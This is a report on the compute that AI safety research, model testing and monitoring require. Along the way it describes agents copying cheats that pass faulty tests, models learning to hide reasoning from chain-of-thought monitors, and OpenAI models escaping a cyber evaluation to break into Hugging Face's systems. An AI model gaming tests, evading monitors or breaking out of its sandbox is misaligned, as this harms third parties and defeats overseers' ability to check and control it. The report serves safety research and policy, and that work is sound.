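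Each agent could make up to 20 tool calls, such as opening a file or running the tests, so the whole project was limited to about 400,000 calls. Vaid does not report what this cost. The study needed hardly any hardware of its own because the commercial models ran on their providers' chips and Vaid used them through the ordinary paid interfaces. One Nvidia L4, a small data centre GPU, was enough for two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters.

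Evaluations use compute in the same way, and the cost rises with longer tasks and more repetitions.

### Studies that need a developer's unfinished models

Many developers now rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch misbehaviour. This only helps if the reasoning shows what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability. To find out what strengthens or weakens monitorability, researchers have to compare models at different stages of training and models given different amounts of training.

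OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. Each model received reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and models of different sizes were then compared at the same level of ability. The larger ones tended to be harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A developer could therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer and get nearly the same ability with a more readable chain of thought, but this would need more inference compute.

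The researchers also tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in the runs and then changed little. Nobody outside the company could have done this analysis, because OpenAI does not release the intermediate versions of its models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has a wider scope, covering pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning shows. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase control. The researchers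 call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The compute for such a study is hard to price. OpenAI trained the frontier models to sell them, so a safety team that tests them during training adds only the cost of the tests. An outside group would also have to pay for the training.

### Research done by AI agents

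AI models are also taking over some of the researchers' work, replacing working hours with compute. In Vaid's study, a program flagged code that looked like cheating, and language models then read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest. McDougall and colleagues used a model to interpret their autoencoders. It read passages that activated an entry, wrote an explanation, and then used the explanation to predict which other passages would activate that entry.

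People could not do this for a full set of autoencoders. The first Gemma Scope had more than 30 million entries. A model with 27 billion parameters that used 10,000 tokens to explain and check each one would process 300 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the job would need 1.6 × 10²² operations, about three quarters of the compute needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model above. In practice, researchers can check a sample.

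Agents that plan and run whole experiments cost more. In August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 or more of inference a day, which comes to about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A safety group of ten working the same way would need $1.5 million a year for its agents, about three times the *Deep Ignorance* contract, and would also have to pay for the experiments the agents ran. OpenAI's figure covers all its research, and safety work may need more or less. Still, it suggests that a group whose main expense used to be salaries could soon run short of compute, even if it never trains a model.

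### Whether the models have to be large

Some researchers argue that safety work has to be done on the largest models because the behaviour that matters doesn't exist in small ones. Google DeepMind makes a mild version of this argument for Gemma Scope 2, saying that covering models up to 27 billion parameters is essential for studying behaviour that only appears at scale. Its example, a 27-billion-parameter biology model that helped to find a possible new cancer treatment, shows a useful ability rather than a safety problem. The model is also not very large, since at 16 bits per parameter it takes up 54 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one H100.

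OpenAI's results are better evidence that some safety research needs large models. If larger models are harder to monitor at the same level of ability, someone who studied only small models would overestimate how well they could monitor a frontier model by reading its reasoning. But the researchers found this pattern by comparing sizes, so they needed the small models as much as the large ones. They also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. Repeating the smaller runs might have taught them more than adding an even larger model.

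Safety methods can also stop working as models grow. The results Lee and colleagues report for other teams' methods show this within a single model family. Each score below is an average of harmful answers and needless refusals, so lower is better.

| Safety training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.2% | 35.3% | 22.6% |
| SafeChain | 45.3% | 37.6% | 31.6% |
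| DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| STAR-1 | 41.9% | 25.6% | 20.4% |

SafeChain and DirectRefusal helped the smallest model but made the largest one worse. A team that had tested only the smallest would have recommended both. STAR-1 helped at every size, though by much less at 4 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion. It is therefore risky to assume that a result from one small model will hold for a larger one. However, these differences appeared in models that run on two H100s. Testing at three or four small sizes takes little compute and can catch many such failures, if not all of them.

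Other findings have carried over from small models to large ones. Vaid saw agents copy an accepted cheat in both of the 8-billion-parameter open models and in every OpenAI model tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in safety training may partly explain this. Size doesn't explain it, since the effect appeared in both small and large models. The ranking of companies may not be stable either. Vaid notes that another team, using a different set-up, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

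*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports tests on several model families and says that reinforcement learning spontaneously makes reasoning more readable. This matches the early part of OpenAI's two frontier runs, but not the flat stretch that followed.

Results from large models can also go out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models had little control over what their chains of thought showed, and that more training after pretraining reduced that control further. In two open-weight families, control rose somewhat with model size and then levelled off. By November OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning could increase control. The two studies may have used different kinds of training, but a developer that had relied on the March result would have had to reconsider it within eight months.

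Safety research therefore doesn't always need the largest models. Small models are good enough for developing a method or discovering an effect, and it makes sense to do most of the work on them because researchers can run many more trials. But tests on small models can't show that a particular frontier model is safe. That requires testing the frontier model itself, which usually means running it rather than training another one like it.

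### Too little compute or too little access

Money for chips would not solve every problem outside researchers have, because they often cannot access the parts of a model they need to study.

| Kind of research | Main use of compute | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model experiments | Brief training of an existing model | Published parameters |
| Training autoencoders | Recording activations and training on them | The model's parameters |
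| Training from the start | Full training runs | Training data; no existing model |
| Behaviour of finished models | Inference | A paid account |
| Effects of frontier training | Training runs and tests along the way | The developer's intermediate models |
| Research by agents | Inference, plus the experiments themselves | A paid account, plus whatever the experiments need |

Vaid's study ran into this limit. In their written reasoning, the agents often gave the acceptance of an earlier cheat as a reason to copy it, but models don't always write down their real reasons, so Vaid also looked at activations. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closed, so Vaid could do this only with Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model's activations scored 0.49 after it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without a label, with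 overlapping margins of error. Nobody outside the companies can check whether their much larger models work the same way inside, and more H100s would not have given Vaid the access needed to do so.

Researchers who cannot get the weights of closed models can study open-weight models instead, and the best of these are only months behind. But compute then limits what they can do. A model with 750 billion parameters, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.4, takes up 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so holding it in memory requires about ten H100s. Training a full set of autoencoders for a model that size would be a far bigger project than Gemma Scope.

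Even the largest companies lack full access to each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI, which had more compute than almost anyone, compared the monitorability of its models with that of its competitors' models. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model because their full chains of thought were available, and it had to leave out models whose full chains of thought were hidden.

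Frontier developers could easily provide some of the missing information. In a LessWrong forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better after pretraining can later do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how these two abilities are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. Developers could get the numbers by testing models they already have, but an outsider would have to train a series of frontier models.

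## How much compute AI companies give to safety research

Anthropic seems to have published the only measured figure for the share of compute an AI company gives to safety research. It estimated that safety took 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. The better-known figure of 20 per cent was a promise by OpenAI, and people who worked on the project say the company never came close to keeping it.

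### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and longtime OpenAI researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to give the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of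 research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If so, the boardroom dispute can't fully explain it.

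Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and said the company would emphasise testing models in development more than theories about future ones. Kahn's account of their reply does not mention the 20 per cent.

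In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reportedly put the team's actual share of compute at 1 to 2 per cent.

### What the 20 per cent could have meant

Nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is about 21,000. That many chips could have supplied all the compute contracted for *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, in less than twelve hours.

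The phrase "over the next four years" is harder to interpret. One of Kahn's sources gave several readings, which imply very different amounts of compute. In the table, an H100e-year is one H100e running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | H100e in use | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20,600 throughout | 82,400 H100e-years |
| 5% in every year | 5,150 throughout | 20,600 H100e-years |
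| 1% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030, then 17,510 | 20,600 H100e-years |

If the reported 1 to 2 per cent refers to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, the team had 1,000 to 2,000 H100e. That is less than half of what the second reading required, but it is consistent with the third. By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute, but on the third reading it had not yet broken its promise, because most of the compute was not due until 2026 or 2027.

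All three readings refer to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the pledge was for a fixed quantity, although it sounded like a lasting fifth of the company's resources. On the most generous reading, that quantity was 21,000 H100e. By the end of 2025, two and a half years after the pledge, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, of which 21,000 would have been 1.2 per cent.

"Secured" adds another uncertainty, because it may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Epoch AI's power-based estimate puts the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2024 at about 384,000 H100e. If OpenAI had already arranged for all of it by July 2023, a fifth would be 77,000 H100e, or 4.4 per cent of its fleet at the end of 2025. If "secured" covered only chips that were running in July 2023, the pledge came to less than 21,000 H100e, since the fleet was presumably still growing that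 autumn.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's 6 per cent figure appeared on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The figure covers 13 to 20 July. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

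Anthropic's reported share of compute for safety research is probably an underestimate. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic left out work that advances both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure how much effort the company puts into safety.

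News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. According to IT之家, it is the share of compute for AI-run research at Anthropic that went to safety, which would be twice the 6 per cent share for the company's research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led research of any kind, which would not be a measure of safety work.

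A single week is also a short sample. If a large training run had started on 13 July, the safety share would have fallen even if safety researchers had used as many chips as before. Anthropic has no ordinary accounts to check the number against. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the number relies on best-effort labels, and quotes the company's registration statement for investors, in which Anthropic says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

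Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute is about 43,000 H100e, twice the size of OpenAI's pledge. This figure assumes that Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 and used about 60 per cent of them for research and development, based on an estimate Gan cites of the company's compute spending that year. The calculation combines figures from different dates, and Anthropic's fleet was probably larger by July, so the true number may well be higher.

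Much less is known about the other frontier developers. Public estimates of OpenAI's compute separate research from inference, but not safety research from other research. For Google DeepMind and Meta, even the total compute available to each laboratory is partly a guess.

### Counting papers, people and policies

Without disclosures of how much compute goes to safety research, people look for substitutes, such as publication counts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind (from 2023), and used a language model to classify each by title as safety, capabilities or something else. It then fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

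The method is easy and anyone can repeat it, but it is a poor measure of compute. The Gemma Scope project, which used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and a study that ran on two H100s each count as one paper. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety work, so the count probably overstates the safety share. OpenAI's sample is only 59 posts over ten years, or about six a year, so one misjudged title can shift a year's raw share by 17 percentage points. According to the study, DeepMind should be compared with the other two cautiously, because adding a paper to an index is different from writing a blog post.

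Staff numbers don't show whether a team gets the compute it requests. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, but a headcount would not have revealed that managers were refusing its requests for chips. Safety indices, such as the one from the Future of Life Institute, grade companies on a range of policies and practices, so a company can earn a good grade for a careful safety framework without disclosing anything about its use of compute. Any of these measures might show a large change over several years, but none can replace a record of which jobs ran on which chips.

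### When one experiment serves two purposes

Even with a perfect record of every computing job, it would be hard to decide which jobs count as safety research. For example, OpenAI studied how readable its models' reasoning stayed during two frontier training runs. Safety research's share of compute would look tiny if only the tests were counted, and absurdly large if the training were counted too.

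Other work serves both safety and capability from the start. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and also makes it more useful to paying customers. Suppose a company uses 6 per cent of its research compute only for safety, 14 per cent for mixed work, and 80 per cent only for capability. Its safety share is 6 per cent if mixed work counts as capability, 13 per cent if half of it counts as safety, and 20 per cent if all of it does. Anthropic counts mixed work as capability. A rival that did the same research but counted all mixed work as safety could report a share more than three times as large.

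Proposals for slowing AI development also have to distinguish capability research from safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid it. They think it is much better to count harmless work as capability research than to miss real capability research, and they don't worry about activities that use very little compute. They say the safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they reject it partly because companies could not then use their remaining compute for safety.

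Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the records that such a definition would need. A company would log each job's GPU-hours, chip type, user, model and data, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals. They argue that companies determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to check their example, in which capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. But if the error is a share of all compute, it is larger than the total Anthropic reported for safety research.

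### An economic model of the trade-off

If a company is to give safety research more chips, someone else has to get fewer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether they should come from customers or from capability research. The model has one developer, which divides its compute three ways:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

where *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research, and *i* the share that serves customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The developer's total compute doubles every six months.

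The pace of capability progress scales with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and better models speed up research further. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research therefore cuts the pace to 71 per cent of its previous level. The takeoff period then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is fairly short because the developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

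Safety research builds up knowledge, at a speed proportional to

½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%).

The first half represents what the developer learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second half depends on compute, with diminishing returns. Tripling the safety share from 5 to 15 per cent makes learning only 37 per cent faster.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, as long as it has not happened yet, is

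(state risk + step risk) × e^(−knowledge).

State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists. Step risk comes from each advance in capability, however slowly the developer makes it. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, and each additional 0.69 units of knowledge halves all later risk. Slower capability research therefore gives knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to each model for longer.

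Gan takes the scale of the risk and the productivity of safety research from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the probability of losing control at full speed is 75 per cent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this probability to 40 per cent.

A regulator then chooses the shares of compute that make catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer.

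#### What the regulator can buy

In the model, the value of customers' services grows with the square root of their compute. If customers' share of the compute drops from 45 per cent to *i*, they lose 1 − √(*i* / 45%) of that value. A loss of 11.5 per cent therefore leaves them with 35.2 per cent of the compute (45% × 0.885²). Capability research keeps its 50 per cent, and safety research gets the remaining 14.8 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent.

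The regulator does better by spending the same budget early. In the best schedule Gan found for compute taken from customers, safety research starts with more than a third of the developer's chips and falls back to 5 per cent by the middle of capability development. This lowers the probability to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects people throughout later development, and customers lose less at the start because there is less compute to give up and the models are weaker. When the probability starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

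Whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers depends on how the research chips are used after the takeoff period ends. At the 14.8 per cent allocation, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces risk by 25 per cent more than taking it from customers, because it also provides more time. But it delays better models and the date when the research chips become free to serve customers. Gan finds that the two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5 per cent of all compute after that date. If customers can use 95 per cent, the extra safety compute should come from their share now. If they can use only 45 per cent, some should also come from capability research.

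Several plausible changes reverse the answer. Once customers give up more than about 30 per cent of their services, taking compute from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking more from customers, even in the 95 per cent case. The same is true at the original budget if the developer already puts more than 64 per cent of its compute into capability research. Gan argues that Anthropic is in that position, because its registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the other 73 per cent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent. The answer also depends on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than estimates.

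#### When safety research also advances capability

The results so far assume that the regulator knows exactly how safety research works. Gan also models a regulator who must fix the shares before learning which of 13 versions of the technology is real. In the ten versions where safety research does nothing for capability, the uncertainty hardly matters. With the 11.5 per cent budget, the best fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with similar rules.

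In the other three versions, safety work also advances capability, and the largest gap is 5.9 points if customers can use the freed chips. This mixed work delays the developer less and harms customers less than the regulator had assumed, so an informed regulator could have required more safety research. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would remove the 5.9-point gap, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This makes the model harder to apply, because the overlap between safety and capability is what company records capture worst.

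Gan describes the percentages as results of one group's judgements about risk, not as forecasts. The model also assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff period ends. If it continues, the rule that looked safest leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model further assumes that auditors can see every use of compute and enforce every share. It sets no limit on how many chips safety researchers can use well, although a team of 25 people would surely struggle to design enough experiments for a third of a frontier developer's fleet. The argument about timing seems more useful than any particular number, though it can also fail if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve.

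### A minimum share for safety

In 2024 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is different from giving safety research a third of the compute, because budgets also cover salaries and "ethical use" is broader than safety research. But Gan's formulas can show roughly what giving safety research a third of research compute would involve.

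If all the extra compute for safety came from customers, capability research would keep 50 per cent of the developer's compute, and safety and customers would each have 25 per cent. Customers would lose about a quarter of their services, more than twice Gan's main budget, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 46 per cent. If the extra compute came from capability research instead, safety would need only 18.3 per cent of all compute, because total research would be smaller. The takeoff period would last 1.8 months longer, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 47 per cent.

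| Allocation | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | roughly 4% | 6% |
| Gan's model at full speed | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's model, constant share paid for by customers | 14.8% | 23% |
| A third of research compute, paid for by customers | 25% | 33% |
| A third of research compute, paid for by capability research | 18.3% | 33% |

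Anthropic would have to multiply its reported share by five or six to reach a third, or by less if its mixed work counted.

The experience of the Superalignment team is a good argument for a binding minimum. The team had to negotiate its budget every quarter against product teams with customers waiting, and it had no rule to appeal to when managers said no. A common minimum would also protect a company that wanted to spend more on safety but feared falling behind its rivals. Compute is practical to regulate this way. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), and EconoTimes reports that the company has discussed reserving some of its compute for safety. Gan's results also offer some support, since fixing a share in advance has little downside as long as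 safety work does not advance capability.

But most safety research doesn't need much compute. A company could satisfy a one-third rule by running wasteful experiments or by moving chips to projects labelled as safety research, neither of which would help outside researchers who lack access to its models. A strict definition of safety research would prevent some of the relabelling, but it would also discourage work that makes a product both safer and better. A constant share would also be a mistake if Gan is right about timing. In Gan's model, spending the same customer budget evenly instead of early leaves the probability of catastrophe almost 7 percentage points higher.

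A limit on capability research avoids the first of these problems. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls to 20 per cent of compute and customers get 51 per cent, which leaves 29 per cent for everything else. The company can sell spare capacity, so it doesn't have to invent safety experiments to fill its chips. But it may then do very little extra safety research, and the benefit would come mainly from the delay. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for both customers and safety research, which would prevent this but again require deciding what counts as safety.

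A minimum share of compute would at least have to avoid the faults of OpenAI's pledge by being based on a company's current compute, not what it had on the day of the announcement, and by setting the amount due each year. No such rule is in force among the leading American developers. Six AI and chip companies made commitments to the White House in September 2026 that cover monitoring, internal controls and outside audits, but Gan points out that these set aside no compute for safety research.

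## What it costs to test models and run safeguards

A rule that reserved chips for safety research would not cover the compute developers use to test and monitor their models. Developers have to test each model before they release it, and many now monitor it afterwards for as long as it runs. A thorough test takes about as much compute for a small developer as for a large one, whereas the compute needed for monitoring grows with every token the model produces.

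### Why agents are expensive to test

Until a few years ago, most evaluations were lists of questions. The model answered each question once, and a program compared the answers with a key. Evaluators also found they could drop most of the questions. For example, researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent (Ghosh and colleagues, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, 2026).

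An agent carries out a task, such as repairing a program, one step at a time. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. At every step, the model processes the record of all the earlier steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the model processes 210,000 tokens in a 20-step task and 20.1 million in a 200-step task, almost a hundred times as many. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, but long tasks still cost far more per step than short ones.

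The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, using nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 an attempt, but running one agent on all the tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829. Model prices explain some of this range. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The software that connects the model to its tools also affects the cost. Exgentic, a separate $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks.

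Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while another, built on a different model, cost $171 and succeeded 42 per cent of the time. A good configuration can therefore save an evaluator a lot of money, but finding one means trying several, and a bad one makes the model look weaker than it is.

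Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task, which is weak evidence because agents perform inconsistently. Ghosh and colleagues cite a case in which success fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. If every attempt had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the second figure would have been under 2 per cent, so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and succeeded by chance on others, and only repeated runs can show which. Running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000, which is two thirds of the compute contract for *Deep Ignorance* and about 0.002 per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

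Tests for dangerous abilities also need repetition because even a rare success matters. If a model completes an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who tries once will probably miss it. The evaluator would need 45 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

Removing items from a test saves much less when the items are agent tasks than when they are questions. The best method so far keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents solved, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. This is sensible for ranking agents but a poor choice for safety testing, because it removes the tasks that no agent has solved yet, where a new danger would show up first.

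### How the token budget changes the result

Evaluators have to stop an agent at some point, usually by capping the tokens it can use on each task. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, examines how this cap affects the results.

The researchers used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of their own. For each task, they took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, and compared that number with the time a skilled person would need. The two are related by a power law:

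tokens = *c* × (human time)^*b*,

where *c* is a constant and *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If *b* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *b* is 0.7, it needs 1.6 times as many.

No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A task eight times as long, about a month of full-time work, would then need between 8^0.7 and 8 times as many tokens, or 129 to 240 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, limited each run to 50 million tokens, and the most expensive run cost less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million. At $1.20 per million, one attempt at the month-long task would cost roughly $155 to $290.

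The institute also gives rough token counts for tasks lasting a minute, an hour and a week, but these rise faster than its own exponent implies, so the exponent is the safer guide. Even the exponent may be too low, because tasks that no agent solved have no token count, and they probably include many long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed. Token counts also vary widely around the trend, and the institute has checked the relationship only for software and cyber tasks.

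A model runs out of tokens first on the longest tasks, so a low cap makes it look as though it can do only short ones. The institute estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, at which a leading model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If the power law were the only factor, twenty times the token budget should have let the model complete tasks at least twenty times as long. The sevenfold increase suggests that the budget severely limited the model but was not the only limit.

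Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so the cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The institute had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60 per cent steeper, that length would double every 2.9 months.

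An evaluator with little money can underestimate a model's abilities. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, which could be the difference between an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one. About 8 per cent of the institute's tasks were solvable only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported those tasks as beyond the model's ability, but an attacker with more money might have got the model to complete them.

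Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, a little over 5 in the example. At that rate, going from 30 to 40 per cent would take about 180 million tokens per attempt. A tester can't simply choose the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. Each success takes 40 million tokens at a budget of 2 million and a 5 per cent success rate, compared with up to 167 million at a budget of 50 million and a 30 per cent success rate. Tokens per success is a useful measure for estimating what an attack would cost, but in this case testing only at the smaller budget would miss most of what the model can do.

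Larger budgets help most in areas such as hacking, where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. They don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### What outside testers run into

In July 2026, several testers told the news site Axios that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, where they had once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. They also said that good benchmarks for security skills were becoming too expensive to build.

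For an existing set of tasks, the usage cap may be a bigger obstacle than the bill, and a larger grant would not help a tester whose connection was too slow. Suppose a tester wanted to run 78 cyber tasks eight times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at that limit, so the 624 attempts would cost about $6,000 and use up to 31 billion tokens. To finish in five days, the tester would need up to 72,000 tokens a second around the clock. With three weeks, about a quarter of that speed would be enough.

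Building harder tests takes money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for a difficult version of a cyber benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running the models.

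Testing a model for dangerous skills can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then required stronger isolation for its riskier research work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes brought great cost and delay, and that many jobs had still not moved to the new environment in August. A small evaluation company would need similar precautions to test the same skills safely, but would not have OpenAI's engineers.

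The institute hopes to forecast a model's performance at high token budgets from runs at lower ones. This should work reasonably well where success rises steadily with the budget, because a tester can extrapolate the trend. It is much less promising for tasks with no successes at low budgets, such as those that models solved only after 10 million tokens, because there is no trend to extrapolate. The institute is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let the model solve harder tasks. A tester who could not afford that budget would at least know that the score was a lower bound.

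Ghosh and colleagues recommend that laboratories, universities and auditors share their full test records in a common format. These groups often pay separately for nearly the same tests, then publish a single score that nobody else can build on. With the full records, the next group could spend its money on new tests. Sharing would help least with the tests that matter most before a release, because nobody outside the company has run the model yet. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm inside the company. That would give testers more time, but also more versions of the model to test.

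### Watching a model at work

Once a model is in use, a developer can have software check what it does. A checker that is itself a language model has to read what the first model wrote, at a cost that grows with the checker's size. If the checker is a tenth of the size of the main model and reads everything once, it adds about 10 per cent to the compute. With several checkers, the total is roughly

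overhead = sum of (checker's cost relative to the model × share of activity it reads).

Developers therefore try to limit how much the expensive checkers read. OpenAI's monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself has several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of misbehaviour such as data theft or unauthorised access. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

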